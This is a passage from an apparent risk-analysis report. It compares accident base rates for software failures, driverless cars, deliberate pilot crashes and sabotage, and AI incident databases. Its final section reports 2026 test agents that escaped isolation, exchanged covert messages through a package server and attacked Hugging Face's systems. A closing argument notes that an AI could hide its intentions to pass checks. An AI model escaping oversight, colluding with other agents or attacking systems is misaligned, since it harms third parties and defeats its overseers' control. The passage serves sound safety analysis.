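None of these theories gives a probability. Perrow's is consistent with a type of reactor having a normal accident once in 1,000 years of operation or once in a million. Williams and Yampolskiy cite the argument that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" when the wait is longer than the system's life. If a reactor has a core-damage accident once in 10,000 years on average, its chance of having one in 40 years is 0.4%. At that rate, the world's 415 reactors would have one about every 24 years, so inevitability matters much more for the industry than for any one plant.

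Perrow made some rough predictions in his encyclopedia entry, and they have turned out too pessimistic. He expected the growth of air travel to guarantee catastrophic accidents every month, but IATA's ten-year average is seven fatal accidents a year, including turboprops. He thought chemical and nuclear accidents were bound to increase, but American plants now report fewer chemical accidents, and Fukushima is the only accident since his prediction that damaged the core of a commercial reactor.

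The grid ranks technologies, but the ranking is hard to check. Aircraft and nuclear plants share a cell, yet accident rates are per departure for aircraft and per reactor-year for nuclear plants, with no natural way to convert between them. Aircraft also stayed in that cell through one of the largest falls in accident rate on record.

The theory gives a reason to expect accident rates to stop falling somewhere above zero, but it does not predict at what level. Like the investigations of unforeseen failures, it justifies raising a risk estimate that covers only single failures, without showing by how much.

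Perrow's work may be more useful on severity. After Bhopal, the American government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest homes was different. Based on this record, the chance that the next such release becomes a catastrophe is about 3% with a Jeffreys prior and 5% with a uniform prior. These figures are for American plants, and the chance was probably higher for a plant beside a crowded city.

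Most accidents stay small because many conditions have to coincide before thousands of people die. Perrow saw another example of this on 1 January 2000, when many computers failed to handle the new date. The failures stayed isolated, partly because people had spent years preparing, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought. But in July 2024, a faulty update to one security program crashed computers at airlines, banks and hospitals around the world within hours.

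## Accidents caused by software in control

The update that crashed computers around the world in July 2024 did not damage any hardware. Software does not wear out the way a valve corrodes, so a program that gives a dangerous result today would have given the same result to the same inputs on the day engineers installed it. Leveson (2004) argues in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* that most accidents involving software happen when the program does exactly what its engineers intended, but in a situation they had not considered.

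One of her examples is a chemical reactor in England whose computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong, the program should leave every setting as it was and sound an alarm. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox when the program had just added catalyst and was only beginning to increase the cooling water, so the program kept the water at a low flow. The reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air, although every component, including the software, had worked as specified.

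### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A system is safe while something keeps its behaviour within certain limits, and an accident happens when the controls in place fail to enforce those limits. The controls can be software, a pressure valve, an operator, a manager or a regulator. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies her work to AI and lists what any controller needs:

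1. A goal, including the limits it must enforce.
2. A way to change the state of the system.
3. A way to observe that state.
4. A model of how the system behaves.

The reactor's program could read the sensors and open the water valve, but its rule for handling faults did not account for how a reactor behaves when it has catalyst and too little cooling. Accidents often begin with this kind of mismatch between the controller's model and the real process. The controller may then take an unsafe action, omit a necessary one, act at the wrong time, or stop an action too soon or too late.

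Software is hard to fit into a fault tree. Engineers can measure how often a pump fails to start, but a program's error appears whenever certain conditions arise, so its frequency depends on how often those conditions occur. Many fault trees contain a box marked "Software Fails", which Leveson calls useless and misleading. Backup copies also help less than they do with hardware, because identical programs make identical errors. NASA once tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, and every software problem in the flight tests came from the extra code that managed the two versions.

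The control model is more useful for explaining accidents than for predicting them. Leveson describes the Challenger disaster as the failure of an O-ring to adequately control the release of hot gas. Almost any accident can be described as a failure of control, so the model gives no accident rate and would be difficult to refute.

### Old code in new conditions

The Therac-25 was a Canadian radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, at least three of whom died. Only 11 machines were in use. For treatment with electrons, magnets spread a weak beam over the patient. For X-rays, the machine fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. In Tyler, Texas, an operator typed the code for X-rays by mistake and corrected it within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software did not detect the correction and fired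 the strong beam with no target in the way. The screen displayed "Malfunction 54", which gave the operator almost no information, and she could continue by pressing a single key.

An older model had the same programming error as the Therac-25, but its electrical safety circuits blew a fuse whenever the settings conflicted. The manufacturer left those circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software. The company's safety analysis excluded programming errors, partly because software does not wear out, and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. After an overdose in Ontario in 1985, the company changed a switch and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer, but four more overdoses followed.

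On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second. A tenth has no exact binary form, so the computer lost about 0.000000095 seconds at each count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, its clock was wrong by 0.34 seconds. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the radar looked for the missile in the wrong place. Engineers had designed the Patriot to move often and run for a few hours at a time, and restarting it would have reset the clock. Israeli data had revealed the problem two weeks earlier, but the warning to crews about "very long run times" did not specify a number of hours. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

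The first Ariane 5 rocket, flight 501, carried guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4. On 4 June 1996, the new rocket's higher horizontal speed produced a number above 32,767, the largest the program had allowed space for, in a calculation that had no purpose after lift-off. The backup computer shut down, and the main one, running the same software, shut down a fraction of a second later. The steering system then treated an error code as flight data, and the rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch with four scientific satellites on board.

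### Too fast to stop

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. According to the regulators' account, an investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute, the program sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast trading firms began passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. An automatic five-second pause on the exchange was enough to steady prices. The exchange disputed how much the selling program mattered, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with helping to cause the crash by placing fake orders.

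Knight Capital, a share-trading firm, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A technician had copied new code to only seven of its eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function. On the eighth server, the switch still turned on that function, which sent out orders without tracking how many had been filled. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then removed the new code from the other seven servers, which spread the fault to all eight.

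In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update with 21 data fields to a program that expected 20, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again each time they started, so staff had to repair them by hand. The company had sent this type of update to all customers at once. If it had begun with one machine in a hundred, the same error might have crashed about 85,000 computers.

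### The 737 MAX

Boeing added a system called MCAS to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines changed how it handled. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS adjusted the tail to push it down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual and assumed that pilots would recognise a fault and correct it within seconds.

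On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the angle-of-attack sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. The pilots raised the nose more than 20 times, and each time the MCAS software pushed it down. The crash killed all 189 people on board. Another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft the day before, but they switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and landed safely.

American regulators then estimated that without a fix the 737 MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over some 45 years, or roughly one every three years. They let it keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed less than five months later, killing 157. At the estimated average rate, the chance of a crash that soon was about 12%, and it should have been lower because the fleet was much smaller than it would later become. The Ethiopian pilots also cut power to the motor,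 but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand, so they restored the power and MCAS activated again.

### What recurs, and what nobody counted

| Case | False assumption | What prevented people from stopping it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, 1985–87 | Operators would not correct settings so quickly | An uninformative error message | At least 3 deaths |
| Patriot, 1991 | The battery would run for only a few hours | No sign that the clock was wrong | 28 deaths |
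| Ariane 501, 1996 | The rocket would fly like Ariane 4 | Only seconds to act | A rocket and four satellites |
| Flash crash, 2010 | High volume meant many willing buyers | Speed of trading | Almost $1 trillion in share value, briefly |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | All servers had the same code | Staff could not find the cause | About $460 million |
| 737 MAX, 2018–19 | One sensor was enough, and pilots would respond in seconds | Missing information, then high speed | 346 deaths |
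| CrowdStrike, 2024 | The update matched the program | Computers crashed before staff could intervene | 8.5 million computers disabled |

The same error can also exist in every copy of a program. Mechanical faults usually appear in one machine at a time, but every MAX relied on a single sensor, and Ariane's backup computer failed for the same reason as its main one. Copying also speeds up repairs, since one corrected program can fix a whole fleet.

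These famous cases cannot be used to calculate an accident rate, because nobody knows how many hours other programs ran without harm. Even the number of software accidents depends on how investigators assign blame. In 1995 the pilots of an American Airlines jet approaching Cali, Colombia, typed "R" to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The flight computer selected a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed, killing 159 people. Leveson lists seven explanations, including pilot error, poor training, the computer's design and inconsistent charts, each of which would fully account for the turn. She adds that investigators blame operators for 70% to 80% of accidents, so some software accidents are probably recorded as human error.

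Other harm never enters accident statistics. Dobbe describes how Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, based partly on a risk-scoring algorithm.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

Automated driving is the exception, because American companies must report crashes to NHTSA and one of them, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, also publishes its mileage. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas through the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with human drivers' crashes on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

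In an independent comparison, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger of IIHS, the insurers' road-safety institute, read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes, many of them trivial (*Rise of the machines*, 2026, preprint). They judged that a reasonable person would have, or might have, reported 22% of them to the police. These included 64 crashes involving Waymo cars without a driver, over about 50 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a third comparison, by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, which used insurance claims and so avoided the question of what drivers report to the police.

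| Comparison | Driverless miles | Result relative to human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million | 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million | 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million | 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims |

The reductions in claims were 86% and 90% compared with recent car models that have modern safety features. Three methods with different weaknesses all show large reductions, which is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver in these places.

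The figure for serious injuries is the least certain. Waymo's percentages imply 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, a 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. Waymo's earlier figures, covering 170.7 million miles to December 2025, also imply three. Either the next 100 million miles brought no serious-injury crashes, where human drivers would have had about 20, or some had not yet been counted. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time, which is most likely for recent crashes.

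Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes. Deaths are so rare that, by the Rule of Three, even 271 million miles without one would not quite be enough to show a rate below the national average of 1.10 per 100 million miles.

### Which human drivers

Waymo's estimate depends heavily on its human benchmark. Drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human crash rate to compensate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. In a September 2026 announcement, Waymo called the evidence "unequivocal" and claimed that at least 841 people had avoided injury. Without the correction, that number would be about 510.

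Location matters even more in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues calculate 1.27. Part of the gap comes from the correction, and most of the rest probably comes from Waymo weighting its benchmark towards dense districts, since Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the whole urban area. They still find that Waymo has 76% fewer injury crashes in the city than human drivers.

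Waymo's injury figures also look better because some of its cars are empty. Of its 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car, and only 19% of those caused a known or possible injury, compared with 45% for occupied cars. If all 64 cars had been occupied and 45% of the crashes had caused such injuries, there would have been about 29 injury crashes instead of 21, which is still about two-thirds below the human rate. Waymo also points out that its reduction in airbag crashes, which do not depend on whether anyone is inside, is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes.

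The human average includes drunk, distracted and reckless drivers. Teoh and colleagues think it is a fair measure of how people drive, but not of how well they could. Critics in New York wanted a stricter comparison, with the taxi and ride-hailing drivers whom robotaxis would replace. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, a report by a campaign group and researchers at Hunter College, claimed that those drivers had one-fourteenth as many serious or fatal crashes per mile as the average vehicle in the city, and that Waymo's rate was higher than theirs. Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*, put Waymo's rate at 1.5 times theirs, but his article now carries a note that the researchers have retracted the analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data.

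The comparison was weak even before the retraction because it rested on three Waymo crashes. Chance alone could have moved the ratio anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. But the critics' argument for using professional drivers as the benchmark does not depend on those figures. Waymo replies that no public data cover professional drivers' crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes.

Nobody can make these comparisons for the other companies, because they publish little or no mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that there is no common yardstick for their safety claims. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types at all companies with the mix for human drivers, which requires no mileage but cannot show whether any company's cars crash more or less often than people do.

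### Uber, Cruise and the cars that left the record

An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. Its sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a bicycle. It discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it could not predict her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and they had added a one-second delay before emergency braking to prevent false alarms. The employee in the driver's seat, who was supposed to take over, was looking at a phone.

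A supervisor also failed to intervene in an earlier crash. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to stay alert, drove into a lorry in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. Dobbe cites the federal investigators' finding that the car's design let him stop paying attention for long periods.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but ran over her. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, but the software had misjudged the situation, as the software at the English reactor had.

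Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, and Cruise stopped driverless operations in the same month as its crash. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to shut down programmes. Most of the remaining mileage therefore comes from a company that has had no comparable crisis, so its crash rate may be a poor guide to the next entrant's.

The statistics also treat Waymo's crashes as independent, although its cars share software. Waymo combines data from successive versions of this software, and a serious error in the next version could affect the whole fleet. Past crashes are a good guide to the everyday risk of the versions that had them, but a much poorer guide to the risk of such an error. Waymo's safety record also partly reflects human help, because its cars can ask remote staff for advice in confusing situations.

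### Closer to AI, but easy to switch off

Software accidents are a better reference class for AI than dam or hull failures, because the controller selects the harmful action. The 2010 selling program resembles misalignment in a small way. It met its volume target while prices collapsed, because its instructions did not include price. The comparison is weaker for neural networks, because engineers train their behaviour instead of writing it line by line, and it is harder to say what they intended the software to do in an unfamiliar situation.

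None of these systems worked around an attempt to stop it. MCAS came closest, because it pushed the nose down again after each correction by the pilots. But it repeated one fixed response to one sensor, and when the earlier Lion Air crew cut the power to the motor, it had no other way to move the tail. A five-second pause in trading was enough on the futures exchange, and a restart would have corrected the Patriot's clock. These measures worked, or would have, because the software did not choose its actions to keep itself running. The accident record therefore cannot show how often a stop would fail against a goal-directed system that can look for other ways to reach its goal, as some AI agents that exceeded their authority in 2026 did.

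The seven cases in the table caused fewer than 400 deaths in total, partly because engineers have kept software away from the most dangerous decisions. In a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), Leveson explains that designers used simple mechanical devices rather than software to protect nuclear bombs against accidental detonation. She considers later, software-dependent systems much less reliable, except for the Space Shuttle's flight-control program. The low death toll would not carry over to AI systems that people trust with such dangerous decisions.

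## Disasters caused deliberately by operators

Human operators occasionally work against the people in charge, unlike the software behind those accidents. A few airline pilots have crashed their aircraft on purpose, and a few employees have sabotaged the plants where they worked. Such cases are rare and often disputed, but they are the closest thing in the disaster record to a controller that pursues its own goals and can respond when somebody tries to stop it.

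### Crashes blamed on a pilot

In at least five crashes of large passenger jets, an official investigator has blamed a pilot's deliberate actions. The table covers only jets above the minimum weight in Boeing's departure data, so that the data can be used to calculate a crash rate.

| Flight | Deaths | Who blamed a pilot | Disagreement between authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan Airlines 350, Tokyo, 1982 | 24 | Japanese investigators | None, though the captain was severely mentally ill |
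| SilkAir 185, Indonesia, 1997 | 104 | American investigators | Indonesia called the cause undetermined |
| EgyptAir 990, Atlantic, 1999 | 217 | American investigators | Egypt blamed a fault in the tail controls |
| LAM 470, Namibia, 2013 | 33 | Namibian investigators | None |
| Germanwings 9525, France, 2015 | 150 | French investigators | None |

The American accident board, the NTSB, concluded that the relief first officer of EgyptAir 990 put the aircraft into its dive, but it did not determine why. On SilkAir 185, both flight recorders stopped before the dive, so the case against the captain was circumstantial, and a Los Angeles jury later blamed a rudder part instead. Both sides in these disputes had a stake in the outcome, since an American company had built both aircraft and the Egyptian state owned EgyptAir.

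### Three undetermined cases

Malaysia Airlines 370 vanished in March 2014 with 239 people on board. Malaysian investigators found that someone had deliberately flown it off its route, but they did not name a culprit or determine what happened, according to Telecinco's *Termina sin éxito una nueva búsqueda de los restos del vuelo MH370* (2026). The latest search covered about half of a 15,000-square-kilometre zone and ended in January 2026 without finding the wreck. The disappearance remains officially unexplained, according to FlightGlobal's *Renewed hunt for flight MH370 fails to identify wreckage location* (2026).

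China Eastern 5735 dived from 29,000 feet in March 2022, killing 132 people. In May 2026 the NTSB released data from the plane's flight recorder after a freedom of information request. AsiaOne's *US report China Eastern jet fuel supply was off* (2026) explains that both fuel switches had moved to "cutoff" at the same time, before the dive. A pilot has to pull each switch up before it will move, so an accidental knock is unlikely to have moved them.

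Regan (2026), in *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022*, quotes an aviation analyst who notes that nobody moved the switches back, as a crew would after a mistake. The recorder lost power at 26,000 feet, which weakens this evidence because the data can't show whether anyone moved them back during the rest of the fall. According to The Straits Times' *Probe into fatal China Eastern plane crash*, China, which leads the investigation, has published no final report and has reportedly cited national security. The evidence points to a deliberate act, but the official cause remains undetermined.

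Air India 171 crashed seconds after leaving Ahmedabad in June 2025, killing 260 people. According to India's preliminary report, as described in Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026), the two fuel switches moved to "cutoff" one second apart, about three seconds after lift-off. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other denied it. The crew moved both switches back within 10 to 14 seconds, but the aircraft was too low for the engines to recover.

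The Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera, citing unnamed sources, reported that the final report on the Air India 171 crash would call the shutting of the fuel switches "almost certainly" intentional. The sources also described American pressure on India to accept that conclusion, as Hindustan Times' *AI 171 pilot 'intentionally shut fuel switches'* reports. Pilots' associations and the captain's family reject the conclusion. A pilots' federation wants investigators to examine an electrical fire on the same aircraft in 2022, though it does not claim that the fire caused the crash, according to Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026).

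In July 2026 a minister told parliament that investigators had so far found no defect in the switches' locking mechanism (Xinhua, *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch*, 2026). In November the government told the Supreme Court that the inquiry was in its final stage, according to Hindustan Times' *Investigation into Air India crash that killed 260 in final stage* (2026). Until the final report appears, this case is undetermined too.

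### How accident records treat intent

Forecasters who rely on the standard aviation statistics will miss most crashes that pilots cause deliberately. Boeing excludes hostile acts such as sabotage and hijacking, injuries that people inflict on themselves or others, missing aircraft, and unexplained crashes. Airbus explicitly excludes suicide. IATA left Germanwings 9525 out of its 2015 accident figures because it was a deliberate act.

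Boeing says it excludes self-inflicted injuries and does not mention pilots who deliberately crash an aircraft, but its tables suggest that it leaves out those crashes too. It counts three Boeing 767s destroyed in fatal accidents, which are the accidental crashes by Lauda Air in 1991, Air China in 2002 and Atlas Air in 2019, so EgyptAir 990 is not included. It counts one such loss in the family of Embraer jets that includes LAM 470's, and that was a 2010 crash in China, so LAM 470 is not included either.

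ICAO's definition of an accident is broader. It excludes the same injuries but not hostile acts, and either serious damage to the aircraft or a missing aircraft is enough by itself. It therefore covers both deliberate crashes and the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines 370.

Accident records can also change years later. A body of expert investigators recently reclassified the 2016 crash of EgyptAir 804 from "unknown" to a fire, and Boeing added it to its accident count. IATA counts Air India 171 among the eight fatal accidents of 2025, but if India concludes that a pilot crashed the plane deliberately, and IATA excludes it as it did the Germanwings crash, the number will fall to seven.

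These exclusions make sense for engineers deciding which faults to fix, but they are poorly suited to estimating a passenger's total risk, which is why Barnett's figures include deliberate attacks.

### The rate, and whether the share is rising

The table below divides Boeing's 998 million departures at the end of 2005, using the estimates from the aviation section.

| Crashes included | 1959–2005 (about 480 million departures) | 2006–2025 (about 519 million) |
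|---|---|---|
| Authorities agree that a pilot was responsible | 1, or 0.002 per million | 2, or 0.004 per million |
| Also those on which authorities disagree | 3, or 0.006 | 2, or 0.004 |
| Also the undetermined cases | 3, or 0.006 | 5, or 0.010 |
| Boeing's fatal accidents, for comparison | About 550, or 1.15 | About 94, or 0.18 |

Even on the widest count, a pilot has deliberately crashed a large jet only about once in 100 million flights since 2006. But because accidents have become much rarer, deliberate crashes rose on that count from about 0.5% of fatal crashes before 2006 to 5% afterwards. The later share is 2% if it includes only the crashes that an authority has blamed on a pilot.

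Most of that increase comes from the fall in the fatal accident rate, which dropped by a factor of about six between the two periods. The share of deliberate crashes would therefore have risen about sixfold even if pilots had behaved as before.

It is harder to tell whether the deliberate rate itself has changed, partly because the answer depends on three crashes whose causes are officially undetermined. With those included, five of the eight crashes came after 2005. If the deliberate rate had fallen as fast as the accident rate, the chance of at least five would be only about 0.3%, which would be strong evidence that improvements in ordinary safety did nothing to prevent deliberate crashes. Without the undetermined cases, two of five crashes came after 2005, and the chance of at least two is about 16%. Investigators of early jet crashes also had poorer flight recorders and may have missed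 some deliberate ones.

Deliberate crashes account for a larger share of deaths than of crashes. An average of 145 people died in each of the eight cases, compared with 49 in Boeing's fatal accidents. Excluding Japan Airlines 350, which came down in shallow water just short of the runway, the flights carried 1,117 people, and one survived.

| Period | Accident deaths in Boeing's count | Deaths that an authority blamed on a pilot | With undetermined cases |
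|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–2014 | About 30,500 | 378 (1.2% of the combined total) | 617 (2.0%) |
| 2015–2025 | About 1,180 | 150 (11%) | 542 (31%) |
| 2016–2025 | 1,181 | 0 | 392 (25%) |

The last two rows differ because Germanwings crashed in 2015, a year with almost no accidental deaths on large jets. Starting the period one year later cuts the share of deaths blamed on a pilot from 11% to zero. The share of deaths caused deliberately has probably risen, but any single percentage for recent years depends mostly on the dates chosen and on a guess about two unfinished inquiries.

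These crashes also limit how far the total risk can fall. Airbus puts the newest generation of jets at 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, excluding suicides. If pilots deliberately crash another 0.01 per million, those crashes make up a fifth of the total, and better engines and bad-weather training would not prevent them.

### Sabotage in industrial plants

The Bhopal gas leak would be the deadliest industrial case if it was deliberate, but its cause is disputed. Union Carbide maintains that a disgruntled worker started the reaction by deliberately connecting a water hose to the tank of methyl isocyanate. Workers and other critics of the company say that water leaked in while staff were washing nearby pipes. In 2010 an Indian court convicted former managers of the company's Indian subsidiary of causing death by negligence.

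Even if a saboteur started the leak at Bhopal, as Union Carbide claimed, that would not explain why so many people died. The refrigeration unit that should have kept the tank cold was switched off, and neither of the systems meant to neutralise or burn escaping gas could cope. The neglected safety equipment would have made the leak a disaster whatever caused it. A forecaster still has to decide whether to count the thousands of deaths under accidents or deliberate acts, and that choice changes the severity of both classes.

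In December 1982, Rodney Wilkinson planted four bombs at the Koeberg nuclear station near Cape Town for the armed wing of the African National Congress, which was fighting apartheid. He worked at the site and knew its layout. The bombs went off before the reactors had started, killed nobody and delayed the station by about 18 months.

In August 2014, someone opened a valve at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium while it was running and drained about 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from its steam turbine. This wrecked the turbine and kept the reactor shut for more than four months. Belgian authorities suspected an insider but have not publicly identified anyone.

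Neither case appears in a count of core damage, because neither damaged a core. No saboteur has melted the fuel of a power reactor, but the record is too short to be very reassuring. By the Rule of Three, 20,600 reactor-years without such an event rule out only rates above about one per 6,900 reactor-years. Commercial reactors have had about one accidental core damage event per 3,430 reactor-years, counting Fukushima once, so deliberate damage could be half as common as accidental damage and still not have happened yet.

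Risk assessments do not fill the gap, because the standard method models only unintentional failures, as Sornette and colleagues point out. Sabotage has no obvious place in a fault tree, whose probabilities depend on failures being at least partly unrelated. In the earlier example, two independent cooling lines failed together only 0.09% of the time. But a saboteur who wants the reactor to overheat can be a common cause of both failures, so once the first line has failed, the second is close to certain to fail too.

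### Defences that work for the wrong person

Safety equipment usually protects against mistakes and often does nothing to stop deliberate harm. On a 737, for example, a pilot must pull up each fuel switch before moving it. This prevents an accidental bump from shutting down an engine, but it hardly slows a pilot who intends to shut one down. Having two engines does not help either, because one person can reach both switches.

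The cockpit door is a clearer case, because a defence against one kind of attacker helped another. After hijackers seized four airliners on 11 September 2001, regulators required strong doors that lock from the inside. On Airbus aircraft like the one Germanwings flew, the lock works as follows:

1. A crew member outside can enter an emergency code, which sounds a warning in the cockpit.
2. If nobody inside responds, the door unlocks for a few seconds. This lets the crew reach a pilot who has collapsed.
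3. Anyone inside can refuse by moving a switch to "lock", which disables the keypad for several minutes. This protects the pilots if a hijacker has forced the code out of the crew.

Cockpit door locks give the person inside the final decision on entry, on the assumption that an attacker will be outside. When the captain of Germanwings 9525 left the cockpit, the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked him out and set the autopilot to descend into the Alps. The captain tried to break down the door during the descent, which lasted about ten minutes. The captain of LAM 470 had also locked out his co-pilot, and the cockpit recorder picked up someone pounding on the door.

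No setting of the lock protects against both hijackers and pilots who lock out a colleague. If the crew could always open the door from outside, so could a hijacker who had the code. Regulators kept the doors, which is defensible, given that the 2001 attacks killed almost 3,000 people and the pilots in the two cases above killed 183. The comparison cannot be exact, though, because nobody knows how many hijackings the doors have prevented.

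European regulators recommended in 2015 that two people stay in the cockpit at all times. They relaxed the advice the following year, and many airlines later dropped the practice. Having other people in the cockpit can prevent a disaster. In October 2023 an off-duty pilot riding in the cockpit of an American regional jet tried to shut down both engines, and the crew stopped him. But the captain of EgyptAir 990 returned to the cockpit and fought for control without success, and the plane crashed, killing everyone on board.

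Other measures address pilots' mental health. French investigators found that Lubitz had a history of depression and had hidden from his employer that doctors had declared him unfit to work. He had also briefly selected the same very low altitude several times on the outbound flight that morning, in what looks like a rehearsal. European airlines must now assess pilots' psychological fitness before hiring them and offer them confidential support. These checks depend on what pilots and their doctors choose to disclose.

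The same weakness would apply to an AI system that worked against its operators while holding legitimate control of equipment. Backup systems, confirmation steps and locks that assume a friendly controller could fail together or work in the system's favour, and it might pass checks by hiding its intentions. The rate of deliberate crashes by pilots is much harder to apply to AI. It describes thousands of different people, almost all of whom wanted to land safely, and a pilot who crashes an aircraft nearly always dies too. Copies of one AI model could all share the same flawed motive, and they would not have to accept their own destruction to cause a disaster.

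## Incidents and tests involving AI agents

AI now has a short record of its own, which should be more relevant to AI risk than the records of airline pilots or power plants. The most relevant cases involve AI agents, programs in which an AI model carries out a many-step task, running commands and often using the internet with little supervision. In 2026 several agents attacked real computer systems that nobody had asked them to touch. An accident rate can't be calculated from these cases because nobody has published how many agents ran without attacking anything.

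### Databases made from news reports

The AI Incident Database relies on reports that people submit, many of them from the press. It accepts alleged harms or near harms that involve an AI system, according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022). Its editors treat each report as evidence and usually add later reports about the same event to the existing entry. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) uses more than 3,000 reports to review incidents ranging from self-driving car crashes to discriminatory algorithms.

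The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has a more automatic system. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the system takes its data from a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor covers both incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have caused harm.

Both collections miss incidents that journalists and other outsiders don't notice, and the OECD acknowledges that its monitor probably covers only a subset of cases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on what counts as an AI incident, and the AI Incident Database uses a growing set of rules because AI has no definitions as clear as aviation's.

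Neither collection measures how much people use AI. The OECD has found that reported incidents are increasing but remain a stable share of all AI-related news events. That share measures news coverage rather than risk. If reported incidents and AI news both triple, the share stays the same, but reported incidents per use fall by 70% if use grows tenfold and rise by 50% if use only doubles.

### The attack on Hugging Face

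The best-documented case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In these tests, called ExploitGym, an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, known as a flag. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards its public products use, to measure the models' full ability. It intended each agent to work in isolation, without internet access.

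Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them found that they could leave each other messages on a server that supplied software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

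According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out through an unknown flaw in the package server and found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the server workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator access to part of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into public repositories and took over a customer's workspace at another company, Modal. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, but found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

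Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings. In mid-May agents in training began leaving each other notes on the package server, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the server. A monitoring alert the next day led staff to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The server crashed under the agents' traffic on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. By the next evening agents were exchanging messages again.

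Nuclear regulators would have scored events like these as accident precursors. OpenAI's staff fixed the flaws they could see, but the managers responsible for incidents did not understand the significance of the message board.

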